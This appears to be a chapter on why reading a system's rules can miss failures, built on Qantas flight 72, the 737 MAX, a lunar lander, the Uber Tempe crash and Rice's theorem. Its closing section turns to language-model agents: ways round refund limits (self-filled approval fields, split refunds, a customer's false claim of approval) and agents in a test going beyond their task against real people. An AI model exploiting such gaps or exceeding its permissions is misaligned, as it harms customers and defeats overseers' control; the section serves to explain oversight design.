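Even after all these checks, it is wise to first run the new rules without letting them control anything. The old rules continue to drive the delivery robot, while a log records what the new rules would have done with the same inputs. The engineer can then install the new rules on a few robots on quiet streets before updating the whole fleet.

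A short trial will probably miss a rare fault. If a fault appears at random, on average once every 1,000 hours of driving, ten robots that each drive eight hours a day would need about 37 days to have a 95% chance of showing it. The company should decide in advance how long the trial will last and what would end it early, such as one collision or three unexplained stops. Otherwise, people may be tempted to excuse each problem as a special case once the trial has begun.

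The engineer also needs a way to restore the old rules, together with their settings and any stored state they need. Somebody should practise this on a real robot before the release, because a backup that nobody has reinstalled may not work. Restoring the old rules also brings back the original fault. If that fault let robots' batteries run flat in the street, the operator will need a temporary measure, such as sending someone to collect them.

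Engineers on Earth could not have intervened in time during Curiosity's landing, so the rover's backup computer ran a simpler version of the landing program, ready to take over if the main computer failed. The engineers called this fallback "second chance", and it was never needed.

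## A reviewed flight-control rule that failed on Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas flight 72 twice pitched its nose down without any command from the pilots. A short rule in its flight-control computers, combined with false data from a sensor unit, caused both dives. Airbus engineers had written the rule in a precise notation, reviewed it, simulated it and assessed its safety, but it still had a flaw. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated for three years, and *In-flight upset* (2011) describes the rule in enough detail for a reader to find the flaw with pencil and paper.

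### The rule for angle of attack

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle at which its wing meets the oncoming air. An A330 normally cruises at an angle of 2° or 3°. If the angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls, so the computers push the nose down when the angle passes a limit. A false high reading can therefore make them push the nose down on an aircraft that is flying normally.

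The A330 has three angle-of-attack sensors, and each sends its readings to the computers through its own electronic unit. For most other measurements, the computers used the median of the three units' values, so that one extreme value made no difference. The median works less well for angle of attack, because sensor 1 is on the left side of the fuselage while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways, sensors 2 and 3 can be wrong by a similar amount, which makes the median wrong too. Airbus therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and kept sensor 3 as a check.

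The computers compared the three readings 25 times a second. Slightly simplified, the rule was:

```
NORMAL         use the average of sensors 1 and 2,
               limiting how fast the result can change

HOLD           if sensor 1 or 2 is too far from the median of all three,
               use the last good value for 1.2 seconds

END OF HOLD    use the average of sensors 1 and 2 once,
               with no comparison and no limit, then return to NORMAL

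AT ALL TIMES   if a sensor stays too far from the median for more than
               1 second, ignore its unit for the rest of the flight
```

If the computers rejected unit 1, they averaged sensors 2 and 3 instead.

Every line has a sensible purpose. The hold keeps a brief error out of the calculation, and the fresh sample at the end stops the computers from relying on an old value for too long. The one-second limit removes a sensor that has failed permanently.

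### One spike, a lasting fault and two spikes

Suppose that the true angle is 2.3° and sensor 1's reading suddenly jumps to 50.6°, as it did on the flight. What happens next depends on how long the false reading lasts and whether it comes back:

| Time since the jump | One short spike | Lasting fault | Two short spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | hold begins at 2.3° | hold begins at 2.3° | hold begins at 2.3° |
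| 0.4 s | sensor 1 returns to 2.3° | sensor 1 still gives 50.6° | sensor 1 returns to 2.3° |
| just over 1 s | hold continues | computers reject unit 1 | hold continues |
| 1.2 s | sensors 1 and 2 average 2.3° | sensors 2 and 3 average 2.3° | sensor 1 gives 50.6° again, so the average is about 26° |

The rule handles a single spike because the sensor has recovered by the time the 1.2-second hold ends. It handles a lasting fault because the computers stop using the broken sensor at the one-second limit, before the hold ends and they take their unchecked sample.

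Two short spikes get past both protections. The first starts the hold but ends too soon for the computers to reject the unit. If the second is present 1.2 seconds after the first began, the computers accept it:

```
(50.6 + 2.3) / 2 = 26.45
```

They then keep using the false reading until the spike ends. The limit on how fast the angle can change makes this worse, because it does not apply to the unchecked sample but does apply once the sensor recovers. The angle can therefore jump from 2.3° to 26° in one step but only fall back gradually.

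### What the aircraft did

Unit 1 began sending false values at 12:40 local time, while the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet. Two minutes later, the computers commanded 10° of nose-down elevator, out of a possible 15°. The stall protection contributed 4°, and a mechanism that counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed contributed 6°. The captain pulled back on the sidestick within about a second, but it had no effect on the aircraft's pitch for roughly 1.8 seconds.

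The aircraft lost 690 feet before it began to climb back. The sudden movement threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. A milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes after the first. The crew landed at Learmonth, the nearest suitable airport.

The flight recorder stored the angle of attack only once a second. It captured a 50.6° spike just before each pitch-down but not the exact spacing between spikes, so Airbus ran simulations. Two spikes 1.2 seconds apart, with the second lasting about 0.4 seconds past the end of the hold, reproduced the elevator movement recorded in the first pitch-down. The second pitch-down required at least four spikes and two holds. The explanation is therefore a reconstruction, but it also fits the fault messages that the computers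 recorded.

The computers checked themselves, but this did not prevent the accident. Each one had two channels that made the same calculations and compared the results. Different teams had written the software for the two channels, which protects against a programming mistake by one team. But both teams had worked from the same specification, so both channels followed the flawed rule. The channels' results did differ during the pitch-down, because the channels had sampled the sensors at slightly different moments. This caused another computer to take over the elevators, but it used the same rule and was controlling them when the nose dropped again.

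### Why the reviews missed it

Airbus had copied the rule from its smaller A320, whose version of the rule has no hold. In December 1991, during a test flight of the A340, a sister aircraft with the same control system, sensors 2 and 3 were briefly wrong at the same time, and the computers rejected sensor 1, which was right. Airbus redesigned the rule and added the hold to fix this.

The engineers deliberately included the unchecked sample in the redesign. Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest that the aircraft could safely use a remembered value while manoeuvring, so the engineers prevented a second hold from beginning until the computers had taken a new reading. A reviewer who asked why the sample was there would have received a good answer, but to find the flaw, the reviewer also had to ask what would happen if the new reading was false.

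The engineers wrote the requirements in a formal graphical language, with a defined meaning for every symbol and strict rules for connecting them. This made programmers less likely to misread the specification. It could not help with the two-spike problem, because the software did what the specification required.

Simulation could have exposed the problem. Airbus had built tools that let engineers feed chosen sensor values into a model of the complete control system before the real one existed. After the accident, the company reproduced the pitch-downs with a tool from the aircraft's original development. The tests of the redesigned rule had included the situation from the 1991 flight and existing regression tests. According to the ATSB, the tests would realistically have included two spikes 1.2 seconds apart only if somebody had already suspected a problem.

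The safety assessment, which ran to more than 2,000 pages, came closest. It listed the exact outcome that later occurred, a "pitch-down command on the elevators that cannot be counteracted by the crew". The engineers rated this outcome "hazardous", the second most serious of four levels, and looked for faults that could cause it. They found one, in which two sensor units gave false angles at the same time, and calculated its probability at less than one in a billion per flight hour. Airbus told the investigators that it had also considered spikes from a single unit and had concluded that the rule could handle them. The rule could handle one spike and most series of spikes, but not all.

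The engineers also relied on a failure analysis from Northrop Grumman, which made the sensor units. The supplier had listed how each component could fail and what the effects would be. None of the listed failures produced frequent spikes. The supplier included a broad category called "indeterminate output", which could have covered them, but did not discuss that possibility. Airbus knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but it had seen very few on any one flight.

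Nobody outside the company was likely to catch the mistake. Europe's aviation regulator told the investigators that a certifying authority would not generally look closely at a change like this one unless it came from a known or high-profile problem.

Experience in service gave no warning either. A330s and A340s flew more than 28 million hours between 1992 and 2009, and flight 72 was the only known case in which false angles from one unit pushed the nose down. That is about 3.6 events per 100 million flight hours, a rate the certification guidance allowed for a hazardous outcome but about 36 times Airbus's own limit of one per billion. A single event gives only a rough estimate of the true rate.

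Spikes from a faulty unit usually did no harm. The same unit had failed in the same way on this aircraft in September 2006, and false stall warnings continued for half an hour with no reported effect on the flight path. On flight 72, the recorder captured more than 40 angle spikes, and the computers filtered out almost all of them. An engineer could have taken either record as evidence that the rule worked.

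### What a reader could have found

The ATSB concluded that engineers could probably have found the flaw by working through every type of input in each of the rule's modes, especially at the transitions between modes. This would include checking what happens if sensor 1 is wrong when the hold ends.

Nothing in the rule compares the new sample with the other sensors' readings, so a false reading goes straight into the average. The only protection left is the one-second limit, which applies only if the sensor has been wrong continuously for more than a second. If a sensor goes wrong, recovers and is wrong again at 1.2 seconds, its false reading will enter the average. A reader can work this out from the text of the rule without knowing electronics or estimating how often it might happen.

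The computers compare the sensors about 30 times during a hold. If sensor 1 can be right or wrong each time, there are 2^30 possible patterns, or more than a billion. A reader can sort them all, because a false value gets through whenever the sensor is wrong when the hold ends but has not been wrong for more than a second without a break.

Almost half of the patterns meet that description, so testers who had let sensor 1 switch freely between right and wrong would have found the flaw quickly, even without reading the rule. The flaw stayed hidden because people tested the kinds of failure they expected, such as a reading that jumps and stays there, one that drifts steadily away, or a single spike.

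A model checker could have missed the same problem. It should find the two-spike sequence if it is given the requirement "one faulty unit must never cause a nose-down command" and a model in which sensor 1 can be right or wrong at every step. If the model contained only lasting faults, the rule would pass. The ATSB doubted that the automated safety analysis available in 2011 would have caught the problem, because projects using it had concentrated on known and fairly simple failures. Bochot, Virelizier and colleagues describe experiments in which Airbus tried model checking on a safety-critical system.

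The investigators had the benefit of hindsight and knew which rule to study, whereas the original reviewers had an entire flight-control system to examine. ATSB accepts that checking every transition in such a system would not be simple, but considers it easier to justify for a small change or a safety-critical function, and the redesigned rule was both. The investigators could not establish how thoroughly Airbus had examined the rule, partly because nearly 20 years had passed. They also found very little research on how engineers review designs for safety problems, so nobody can say how often a competent reviewer would have asked the right question.

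A reviewer who asked that question might still have struggled to persuade colleagues to protect the aircraft against a pattern none of them had ever seen. The strongest argument would have been that some protections were simple. For example, the computers could have rejected any single reading outside a plausible range, and 50.6° is far above the 1° to 10° at which an A330 typically flies. But extra checks add complexity and can introduce faults of their own, as the hold had done.

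### What no reading of the rule could show

A reader of the rule could have shown that two spikes would push the nose down, but could not have shown that a sensor unit would ever send them. That fault arose in separate equipment, whose workings are not part of the rule.

The unit probably attached the value of one measurement to the label of another. It sent each value as a binary number, in which every position stands for a fixed amount. The position worth 32,768 feet in an altitude was worth 45° in an angle, and the position worth 4,096 feet was worth 5.625°. Together, the two positions add up to 36,864 feet, close to the aircraft's altitude of 37,000 feet at the time. Read as an angle, they give 50.625°, the same value as the spike that the flight recorder stored.

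The unit also marked these false angles as valid, because none of its internal tests checked for this kind of error. The investigators never found what triggered the failure. They considered a software bug and electromagnetic interference unlikely, and did not have enough evidence to say whether a high-energy particle had struck a chip. Only three cases were known in more than 128 million hours of operation. A reader of the flight-control rule could not have estimated that rate, and the supplier had missed this type of failure in its own analysis.

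Knowing the rule would not have helped the pilots much either. The A330 does not display angle of attack to its crew, so they could not have seen the spikes. They could have prevented the pitch-downs only by switching off the part of unit 1 that sent the angle. They received no message to do so, and they had two minutes to work it out amid false stall and overspeed warnings. The ATSB judged that they could not reasonably have been expected to do this.

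Eight days after the accident, Airbus told crews to switch off a unit that showed signs of this failure. When the same fault appeared on another Qantas A330 that December, the pilots switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down. They needed a clear instruction and a visible warning, but did not have to understand the rule.

Airbus later removed the 1.2-second hold and had the computers reject a unit whose angle readings oscillate. This repair works whatever causes the spikes. The company also checked how its other rules would handle spikes of different sizes, lengths and frequencies. It found several weaknesses, none significant, and all in situations where one of the three units was already out of use. The investigators reviewed a sample of published manuals and checklists for designers. Many recommended checking input values, but none appeared to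 mention a series of spikes. Airbus has since added what it learned about patterns of false data to its own guidance.

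## Failures that the rules do not show

The flaw behind Qantas flight 72 was in the text of a rule, where a careful reader could have found it. In many other failures, the cause is partly or wholly outside the rules, so a person can read every line correctly and still approve a dangerous system.

| Failure | Where the cause lies |
|---|---|
| False input | In a sensor or in the computer's memory |
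| Unforeseen situation | In surroundings that the designers did not expect |
| Interaction and timing | In what sensible rules do together over time |
| Unknown mode | In a mismatch between the system's state and the operator's idea of it |
| Missing rule | In a line that nobody wrote |
| Wrong aim | In what the designers wanted the system to do |
| Concealment | In an author's wish to mislead the reader |

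Real accidents often belong in several rows. Both Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved a false input and a harmful interaction between rules and pilots. In the first crash, a warning that should have appeared also did not.

### False input

A rule's text names something in the world, such as the angle of attack, but the machine acts on a number that may be wrong. The 737 MAX had a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) so that the nose would not pitch up too easily at high angles of attack. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account of the first crash, describes how it worked. Simplified, the rules were:

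```
IF    the autopilot is off
and   the flaps are up
and   the angle of attack is above the limit for this speed
THEN  move the stabiliser to push the nose down, by up to 2.5°

IF    the angle of attack falls below a reset limit
THEN  return the stabiliser to where it was

IF    the pilot presses and releases the trim switches
THEN  stop; after 5 seconds, start again
```

The top rule looks sound because pushing the nose down is the right response to an excessive angle of attack, but it does not specify where the angle reading comes from. The 737 MAX has a sensor on each side of the fuselage, and MCAS used only one of them on any flight. On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, it used the left one, which read about 21° higher than the right. A workshop had miscalibrated this sensor during a repair, and nobody noticed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.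 The aircraft hit the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, according to ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*.

Five months later, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports four nose-down commands on that flight, all triggered by a false reading from the left sensor.

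A trace of MCAS's decisions on these flights would show no fault, because the input, the rule and the action all agree. An investigator has to compare the input with another source to find the fault. This was easy after flight 610 because the flight recorder had stored the readings from both sensors.

Engineers can look for such weaknesses before release with a failure modes and effects analysis, in which they work out what would happen if each part failed. KNKT concluded that this could have exposed MCAS's dependence on one sensor. The analysis was required only for failures rated "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Boeing had mistakenly rated an unwanted MCAS command as "major", so it did not have to do the analysis, which was the check most likely to correct that rating. The rating assumed that pilots would react within three seconds and fully undo the command. In the simulator tests behind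 it, Boeing moved the stabiliser by only 0.6°, the limit at high speed, although MCAS could move it by 2.5° at low speed. The tests also did not include a false angle of attack.

The rating also determined how often the failure could acceptably happen, which was once in 100,000 flight hours if it was major and once in 10 million if it was hazardous. Boeing reported 25 stall warnings, mostly due to angle-of-attack failures, in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s. That is about one in 10 million hours, so even on this record a single sensor's failure rate was at the limit for a hazardous failure. The FAA (2020), the American aviation regulator, says Boeing's revised software uses both sensors.

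Data can also be corrupted after a sensor has measured correctly. On 28 November 2025, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls of its A320 family depend on. The discovery followed an incident in which an aircraft's nose reportedly dropped without a command. The Nation Thailand's *Airbus Confirms A320 Fleet Fix Near Completion After Global Safety Scare* identifies it as a JetBlue flight in October. ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025) describes an emergency order from Europe's regulator to install a suitable flight-control computer before an aircraft's first flight on 30 November. The recall covered more than half of the world's A320-family fleet, according to industry sources quoted in ARY News' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025). Within days, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed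 the change.

Radiation can corrupt a rule in memory by turning a stored 0 into a 1, or the reverse. Suppose a delivery robot stores its battery threshold of 15% as 00001111. If the second digit flips, the number becomes 01001111, which is 79, and the robot heads for the charger whenever its battery is under 79%. The auditor's copy of the rules still gives 15%. Comparing that copy with the installed file may not reveal the error, because the file can be intact while the working copy in memory is wrong. Engineers can deliberately change stored digits to test whether the system detects the error or does something dangerous.

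### A situation outside the designers' assumptions

Since inputs can be false, many systems filter them. In Japan's first private attempt to land on the Moon, a filter of this kind caused the crash by rejecting a true reading. The Japanese company ispace had written software that, simplified, contained this rule:

```
IF    the measured altitude is too far from the estimated altitude
THEN  ignore the measurement and keep the estimate
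```

The lander's filter looks like good engineering. Mehta explains in *Moon Monday #129* that it was there to keep the lander's motion stable if hardware failed. The computers on Qantas flight 72 could have used a comparison like the filter's at the end of their 1.2-second hold.

On 25 April 2023, the lander flew over the rim of a crater, and the ground beneath it dropped by about 3 km. The sensor correctly measured a sharp rise in altitude, but according to ispace (2023), the software treated the jump as a sensor fault and rejected the sensor's altitude readings from then on. The software calculated that the lander had reached the surface when, SpaceNews reports, the lander was still 5 km up.

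One rejection can become permanent. Suppose the estimate is 6 km, the measurement is 9 km and the filter allows a difference of 1 km. After the lander descends 2 km, the estimate is 4 km and the measurement is 7 km. The difference is still 3 km, so the filter rejects the new measurement too, and it will keep rejecting measurements unless something else corrects the estimate.

A reader could have worked this out from the rule and asked what would happen if the ground suddenly dropped. But the reader could not have learned from the text whether there was a cliff on the route. ispace had changed the landing site after completing its critical design review in February 2021. It found that its many landing simulations had not adequately covered the terrain on the way. The filter became unsafe though no one had edited it, as the delivery robot's battery threshold did after the delivery company added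 more distant customers.

To catch this, engineers can write each rule's assumptions beside it, for example "the ground never drops by more than 1 km between readings". Anyone who moves the landing site can then check the assumption against a map and simulate the new route. A monitor could also count consecutive rejected readings. A single odd reading suggests a glitch, while a hundred that agree with one another suggest that the estimate may be wrong. But a broken sensor can also give consistent readings, so the software needs another source of altitude to tell which is wrong.

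### Interaction and timing

Rules that are each sensible can combine badly as time passes. Take the delivery robot that stopped at 13:50 because a wet leaf covered its distance sensor, and suppose this time that nobody complains. In the twenty minutes after it stopped, its battery fell by two percentage points. At that rate, the rest of the day goes like this:

| Time | Distance reading | Battery | Rule that applies | Action |
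|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:50 | 1.4 m | 63% | 1 | stop |
| 17:50 | 1.4 m | 39% | 1 | stop |
| 22:00 | 1.4 m | 14% | 1 | stop |
| 00:20 | none | 0% | none | none |

At 22:00 the battery is low enough to trigger the battery rule, but the obstacle rule takes priority, so the robot stays where it is until its battery is flat. A reader who checks the rules one situation at a time will approve of stopping when an obstacle is near and the battery is low, because stopping is right for a minute and becomes wrong only when it lasts for hours.

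The robot stops being useful without a collision or an error message. A model checker can find this failure, as it can find the case of an obstacle that never goes away, as long as the model allows a reading that never changes. A monitor that called the operator whenever the robot had not moved for ten minutes would be simpler. The operator would then hear about the leaf at 14:00, when the battery was still at about 62%.

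Harmful interactions can also involve people's actions. The 2.5° limit in the MCAS rules applied only to a single command, though it looks like a limit on how far the system could move the stabiliser in total. If the false reading persisted and a pilot briefly pressed the trim switches, MCAS could give another command five seconds after the pilot released them. The new command started from the stabiliser's current position, so the movements could add up.

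Late in flight 610, one command moved the trim from 5.4 units to 3.4 in eight seconds (one unit is one degree). The first officer brought it back only to 3.6, leaving a net nose-down change of 1.8°. Two more changes of that size would have used up the remaining nose-down range. The force needed on the control column eventually reached 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75.

KNKT lists three ways a crew could have recovered: by leaving the trim switches alone, holding them long enough to undo each command, or cutting off power to the stabiliser motor. The captain had been undoing the commands, but handed control to the first officer without explaining that this was necessary. Boeing's manuals for pilots did not mention MCAS, so neither pilot could have worked this out from the rules. On the aircraft's previous flight, with the same faulty sensor, a different crew took 3 minutes and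 40 seconds to understand the problem, then cut off power to the motor and landed safely.

During development, Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated commands and judged them no worse than a single command, because they assumed that pilots would fully undo each one. They could have tested this assumption in a simulator with airline pilots who did not know what was coming. The revised rules allow only one command each time the angle becomes too high, and they stop moving the stabiliser before the pilots lose the control they need to recover.

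### An operator who does not know the current mode

Even an operator who knows every rule can mispredict the system if they are wrong about its current state. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, analysed a case from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated DC-9 and MD-88 aircraft. The autopilot had one setting for how to climb and a separate setting, called altitude capture, for whether to stop at a chosen height. A captain who had permission to climb to 5,000 feet did the following:

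| Event | How the autopilot climbs | Will it stop at 5,000 feet? |
|---|---|---|
| Captain sets 5,000 feet and a rate of climb | at that rate | yes |
| At 4,000 feet, captain selects a fixed airspeed | at that airspeed | yes |
| Three seconds later, autopilot begins to level off | on a levelling-off path | yes |
| A tenth of a second later, captain sets a faster climb | at the new rate | no |

When the autopilot began to level off, it also switched off altitude capture, which it no longer needed. The captain then changed the rate of climb, which normally doesn't affect the height at which the aircraft stops climbing. But here it cancelled the levelling-off, and nothing was left to end the climb. As the aircraft passed its assigned height, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet after the captain intervened.

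Both of the autopilot's rules look reasonable when read. One switches off a setting that is no longer needed, and the other lets the pilot choose a new rate of climb. The only sign that they had combined was that the letters "ALT" had disappeared from a small display window. Nobody can be expected to read a display and reconsider an action within a tenth of a second, so knowing the rules better would probably not have helped the captain.

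Rushby's method compares the rules with what an operator is likely to believe. In this case, a pilot would likely believe that altitude capture, once on, stays on until the aircraft reaches the chosen height or the pilot switches it off. Rushby wrote this belief and the autopilot's rules as two small state machines, and had a program search for any sequence of events after which the two no longer matched. In 0.24 seconds it found the sequence that had surprised the captain, in which the pilot switches on capture, the aircraft approaches the chosen height, and the pilot selects a rate of climb.

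Leveson and Palmer had already found the problem by reading a formal description of the autopilot. They looked for features known to confuse operators, including mode changes that the pilot did not command. So reading can find this kind of fault if the reader knows what to look for. Their proposed repair kept capture on until the aircraft reached its target height, but Rushby tested the repair by search and found that pressing the altitude-hold button would now cancel capture. Leveson and Palmer had not reported this from their manual examination, although they had warned that the repair might have side effects.

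Rushby undid that part of the repair, and the search found another surprise. If the pilot pressed the capture button again during levelling-off, the setting switched off but the aircraft still levelled off. Rushby then made the model ignore the button during levelling-off, and the search covered all seven reachable states without finding a disagreement.

Rushby did not know whether the model matched the real autopilot, so these later surprises may never have existed on an MD-88. The method also depends on guessing correctly what pilots believe. Still, it lets engineers test a display before they build it. Rushby modeled a pilot who sometimes misremembers whether capture is on, and added a light that shows the true setting. The surprises disappeared if the pilot checked the light before every action. Engineers would need a flight simulator to find out whether busy pilots would do that.

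### A missing rule

Someone who reads a system's decision rules can judge the rules that are there, but the text does not show where a rule is missing. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The official American report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the car's software had no rule for treating a pedestrian outside a crosswalk as someone trying to cross the road.

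The car first had to classify each object, partly with methods that nobody could read as rules. It then predicted the object's path by rules that people could read, which NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes:

| Object | Predicted movement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle or bicycle in a lane | usually along the lane |
| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | no assumed goal; the software could use earlier movement |
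| Unknown object | none |

Another rule made the gap worse by having the software discard the record of where an object had been whenever it changed the object's class. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four and a half seconds it changed her class repeatedly, between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, but never to pedestrian. After each change it no longer used the earlier readings, which showed her moving steadily across the road. It did not predict that she would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

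The missing rule was therefore not the only cause. If the software had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, it might have predicted her path from her movement. But engineers writing a rule for people who cross between crosswalks would have had to ask how the car would recognise such a person. Uber later added such a rule and also changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changed.

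Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and some operators had encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. Operator training covered this danger, but the company had not accounted for it in the rules. An auditor can look for such gaps by asking people who know the route, before they see the rules, to list what happens there. Someone must then point to the line in the rules that handles each item.

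An independent safety system can also catch cases that the main rules omit. The car, a Volvo, came with automatic emergency braking, but Uber had switched it off to avoid possible radar interference. In later tests, a standard Volvo of the same model avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or hit it at a much lower speed. The other safeguard was the human operator, who was looking at a phone. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause and estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting and still prevent the crash.

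### A wrong aim carried out correctly

The Tempe car did have rules for an emergency, and it followed them exactly:

```
IF    avoiding a collision needs very hard braking
THEN  do not brake for 1 second

IF    the danger remains after that second
and   the permitted braking can prevent the collision
THEN  brake as hard as permitted

IF    the danger remains after that second
and   the permitted braking cannot prevent the collision
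THEN  sound an alert and slow down gradually
```

The car travelled nearly 19 m during the one-second wait. By then it could no longer avoid the woman, so it sounded the alert and began to slow gradually, and it hit her at 39 mph. Anyone who reads the last rule can see that the car will not brake hard just to make a collision less severe. Whether this is a mistake depends on the rules' purpose. Uber wanted to prevent false alarms from causing violent braking, and relied on the operator to handle real emergencies. If the aim is to limit injuries, the rule is plainly wrong. The NTSB concluded that it increased the risk of testing on public roads, and Uber later changed it.

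An inspector therefore needs a separate statement of what the system should achieve, preferably written by people who had not yet seen the rules. Suppose the delivery robot stops for a parked bicycle on a narrow pavement and blocks a person in a wheelchair. Its trace shows no broken rules, and its owner may be satisfied because nobody was hit. But if the statement of purpose includes "leave room for a wheelchair", the same trace is evidence of a failure. Without such a statement, the inspector can confirm only that the robot obeyed its rules. The game-playing agent also obeyed its rules when it punched monkeys for points and ignored its joey.

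A warning on the 737 MAX shows how much a written purpose can help a reader find errors. Boeing required every aircraft to display a message if its two angle-of-attack sensors differed by at least 10° for 10 seconds. Another company wrote the software, which displayed the message only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack indicator, as about 20% had. This was an error only because it did not meet Boeing's requirement. Someone who read only the software might think it was correct, because a message about the angle of attack seems to belong with the indicator.

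Boeing noticed the discrepancy in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. It decided the missing message did not affect safety and scheduled the correction for 2020. Lion Air had not bought the indicator, so its crews saw no message about the 21° difference. KNKT concluded that the message would probably have led mechanics to the faulty sensor after the previous flight. The written requirement made the error visible, but Boeing misjudged its importance.

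Someone who wants to deceive an auditor can also write rules that look harmless, so an auditor with reason to distrust whoever wrote them needs independent tests and evidence from outside the rules.

### What no general procedure can decide

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no program can read an arbitrary program and report everything it might do. Rice's theorem applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. It states that no procedure can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary program has that property.

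The reasoning is short enough to follow with the delivery robot. Suppose somebody had built a perfect checker that could tell, for any robot program, whether the robot would ever drive at an obstacle. Take any program P that only calculates and cannot move the robot, and put it into this one:

```
1. run P until it finishes
2. drive at the nearest obstacle
```

The robot will drive at an obstacle if and only if P finishes, so the perfect checker would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

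Rice's theorem still allows many useful checks. A checker can be right about many useful programs and answer "don't know" about the rest. Engineers can also write rules only in forms that a computer can always analyse. The theorem assumes programs with unlimited memory, and if a system has a fixed number of states, model checking can in principle cover them all. The theorem therefore doesn't justify a supplier's failure to check a three-line rule list.

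### How the number of states grows

For finite systems, the difficulty is the number of states. Take the delivery robot with the two modes DELIVERING and CHARGING. An obstacle is either near or not, and the rules distinguish only three battery ranges: under 15%, from 15% to 90%, and over 90%. That gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. If several robots share a pavement and can get in one another's way, the numbers multiply:

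| Robots | Combined states |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 144 |
| 7 | 35,831,808 |
| 10 | 61,917,364,224 |
| 100 | about 8 × 10^107 |

Every robot follows the same few lines, so the rules look the same to a reader whether there is one robot or a hundred. In 2002, Rushby described searches of tens of millions of states as routine, which would cover seven robots. Methods that handle large groups of states together can often cover many more states. No computer could visit the states of a hundred robots one by one, so engineers would have to simplify the problem, for example by proving that one robot behaves safely whatever the others do.

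A computer can check all 12 states of a single robot almost instantly, and a patient person could do it by hand, so a company cannot use Rice's theorem or the growth of states as an excuse to skip a complete check of a system this small. But the check covers only what is in the model. The MCAS rules would have passed a complete check of the requirement "push the nose down only if the angle-of-attack reading is above the limit", because on both fatal flights the reading was above it.

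To find such failures, the engineer has to represent the world separately from the readings. For the robot, this means adding one fact, whether something is really in the way, which doubles the 12 combinations to 24. The search can now find a case in which the path is clear but the sensor reports an obstacle, so the robot waits until its battery is flat. A rule that calls the operator after ten minutes would deal with that. The search can also find a case in which a child is in the way but the sensor reports a clear path, so the robot drives on. The robot needs another sensor to prevent this, because any rule that uses only the distance reading and the battery level would have the same inputs on an empty pavement and would stop the robot there too.

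## Language-model agents, whose rules are only partly written down

The delivery robot's program contains every rule the robot follows, even if those rules are inadequate. An agent built on a language model also has some written rules, but much of its decision logic is in a neural network's learned numbers, which nobody can read line by line.

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. An engineer turns it into an agent by running it in a loop. A program gives the model instructions and a record of events so far, and the model writes what to do next. If the model requests a tool, such as search or email, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again.

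Suppose the delivery company uses such an agent to handle complaints. The agent can look up a robot's trace, write to customers and issue refunds. An overseer has several things to read, and they differ in how much they affect what the agent does:

| What the overseer reads | Its effect on the action |
|---|---|
| Code and permissions around the model | determines which actions are possible |
| The company's instructions to the agent | influences the choice |
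| The developer's published principles | influences the choice, through training |
| The model's written reasoning | influences the choice and partly reports on it |
| Internal activity translated into text | only reports on it |

### Limits in code and requests in words

The company wants a supervisor to approve any refund over £50. It could put a sentence in the agent's instructions: "Ask a supervisor before refunding more than £50." Or it could put the limit in the program that pays the refunds:

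```
if refund > 50 and no supervisor has approved it:   reject
otherwise:                                          pay
```

This program will reject an unapproved refund of £60 whatever the model writes. An auditor can read it like any other rule and find its gaps. The limit applies to each refund separately, so the agent can pay £40 twice for the same parcel, much as the 2.5° limit on MCAS applied only to a single command. The auditor also has to find out how the program checks for a supervisor's approval. If the agent fills in the approval field itself, it can issue refunds over the limit without a supervisor.

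Code of this kind limits what the agent can do, but the model still determines whether a customer gets £5 or £50. A broad permission can also make narrower restrictions ineffective. If the agent may write and run its own programs, it can do anything the machine allows those programs to do. The auditor then has to read the machine's permissions for files, passwords and network connections, because the list of tools shows little of what the agent can do.

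The sentence in the instructions, by contrast, reaches the model as text, along with the customer's message and everything else in the record. Training has made the model likely to follow its instructions, but no part of the system checks the refund against the sentence. The model may nearly always follow the sentence in tests, but it may not do so when a customer writes that a supervisor has already agreed.

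The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, learned in 2026 how much an agent's permissions matter. In a test of hacking ability, it gave agents internet access so they would have a real attacker's tools. In a few runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests.

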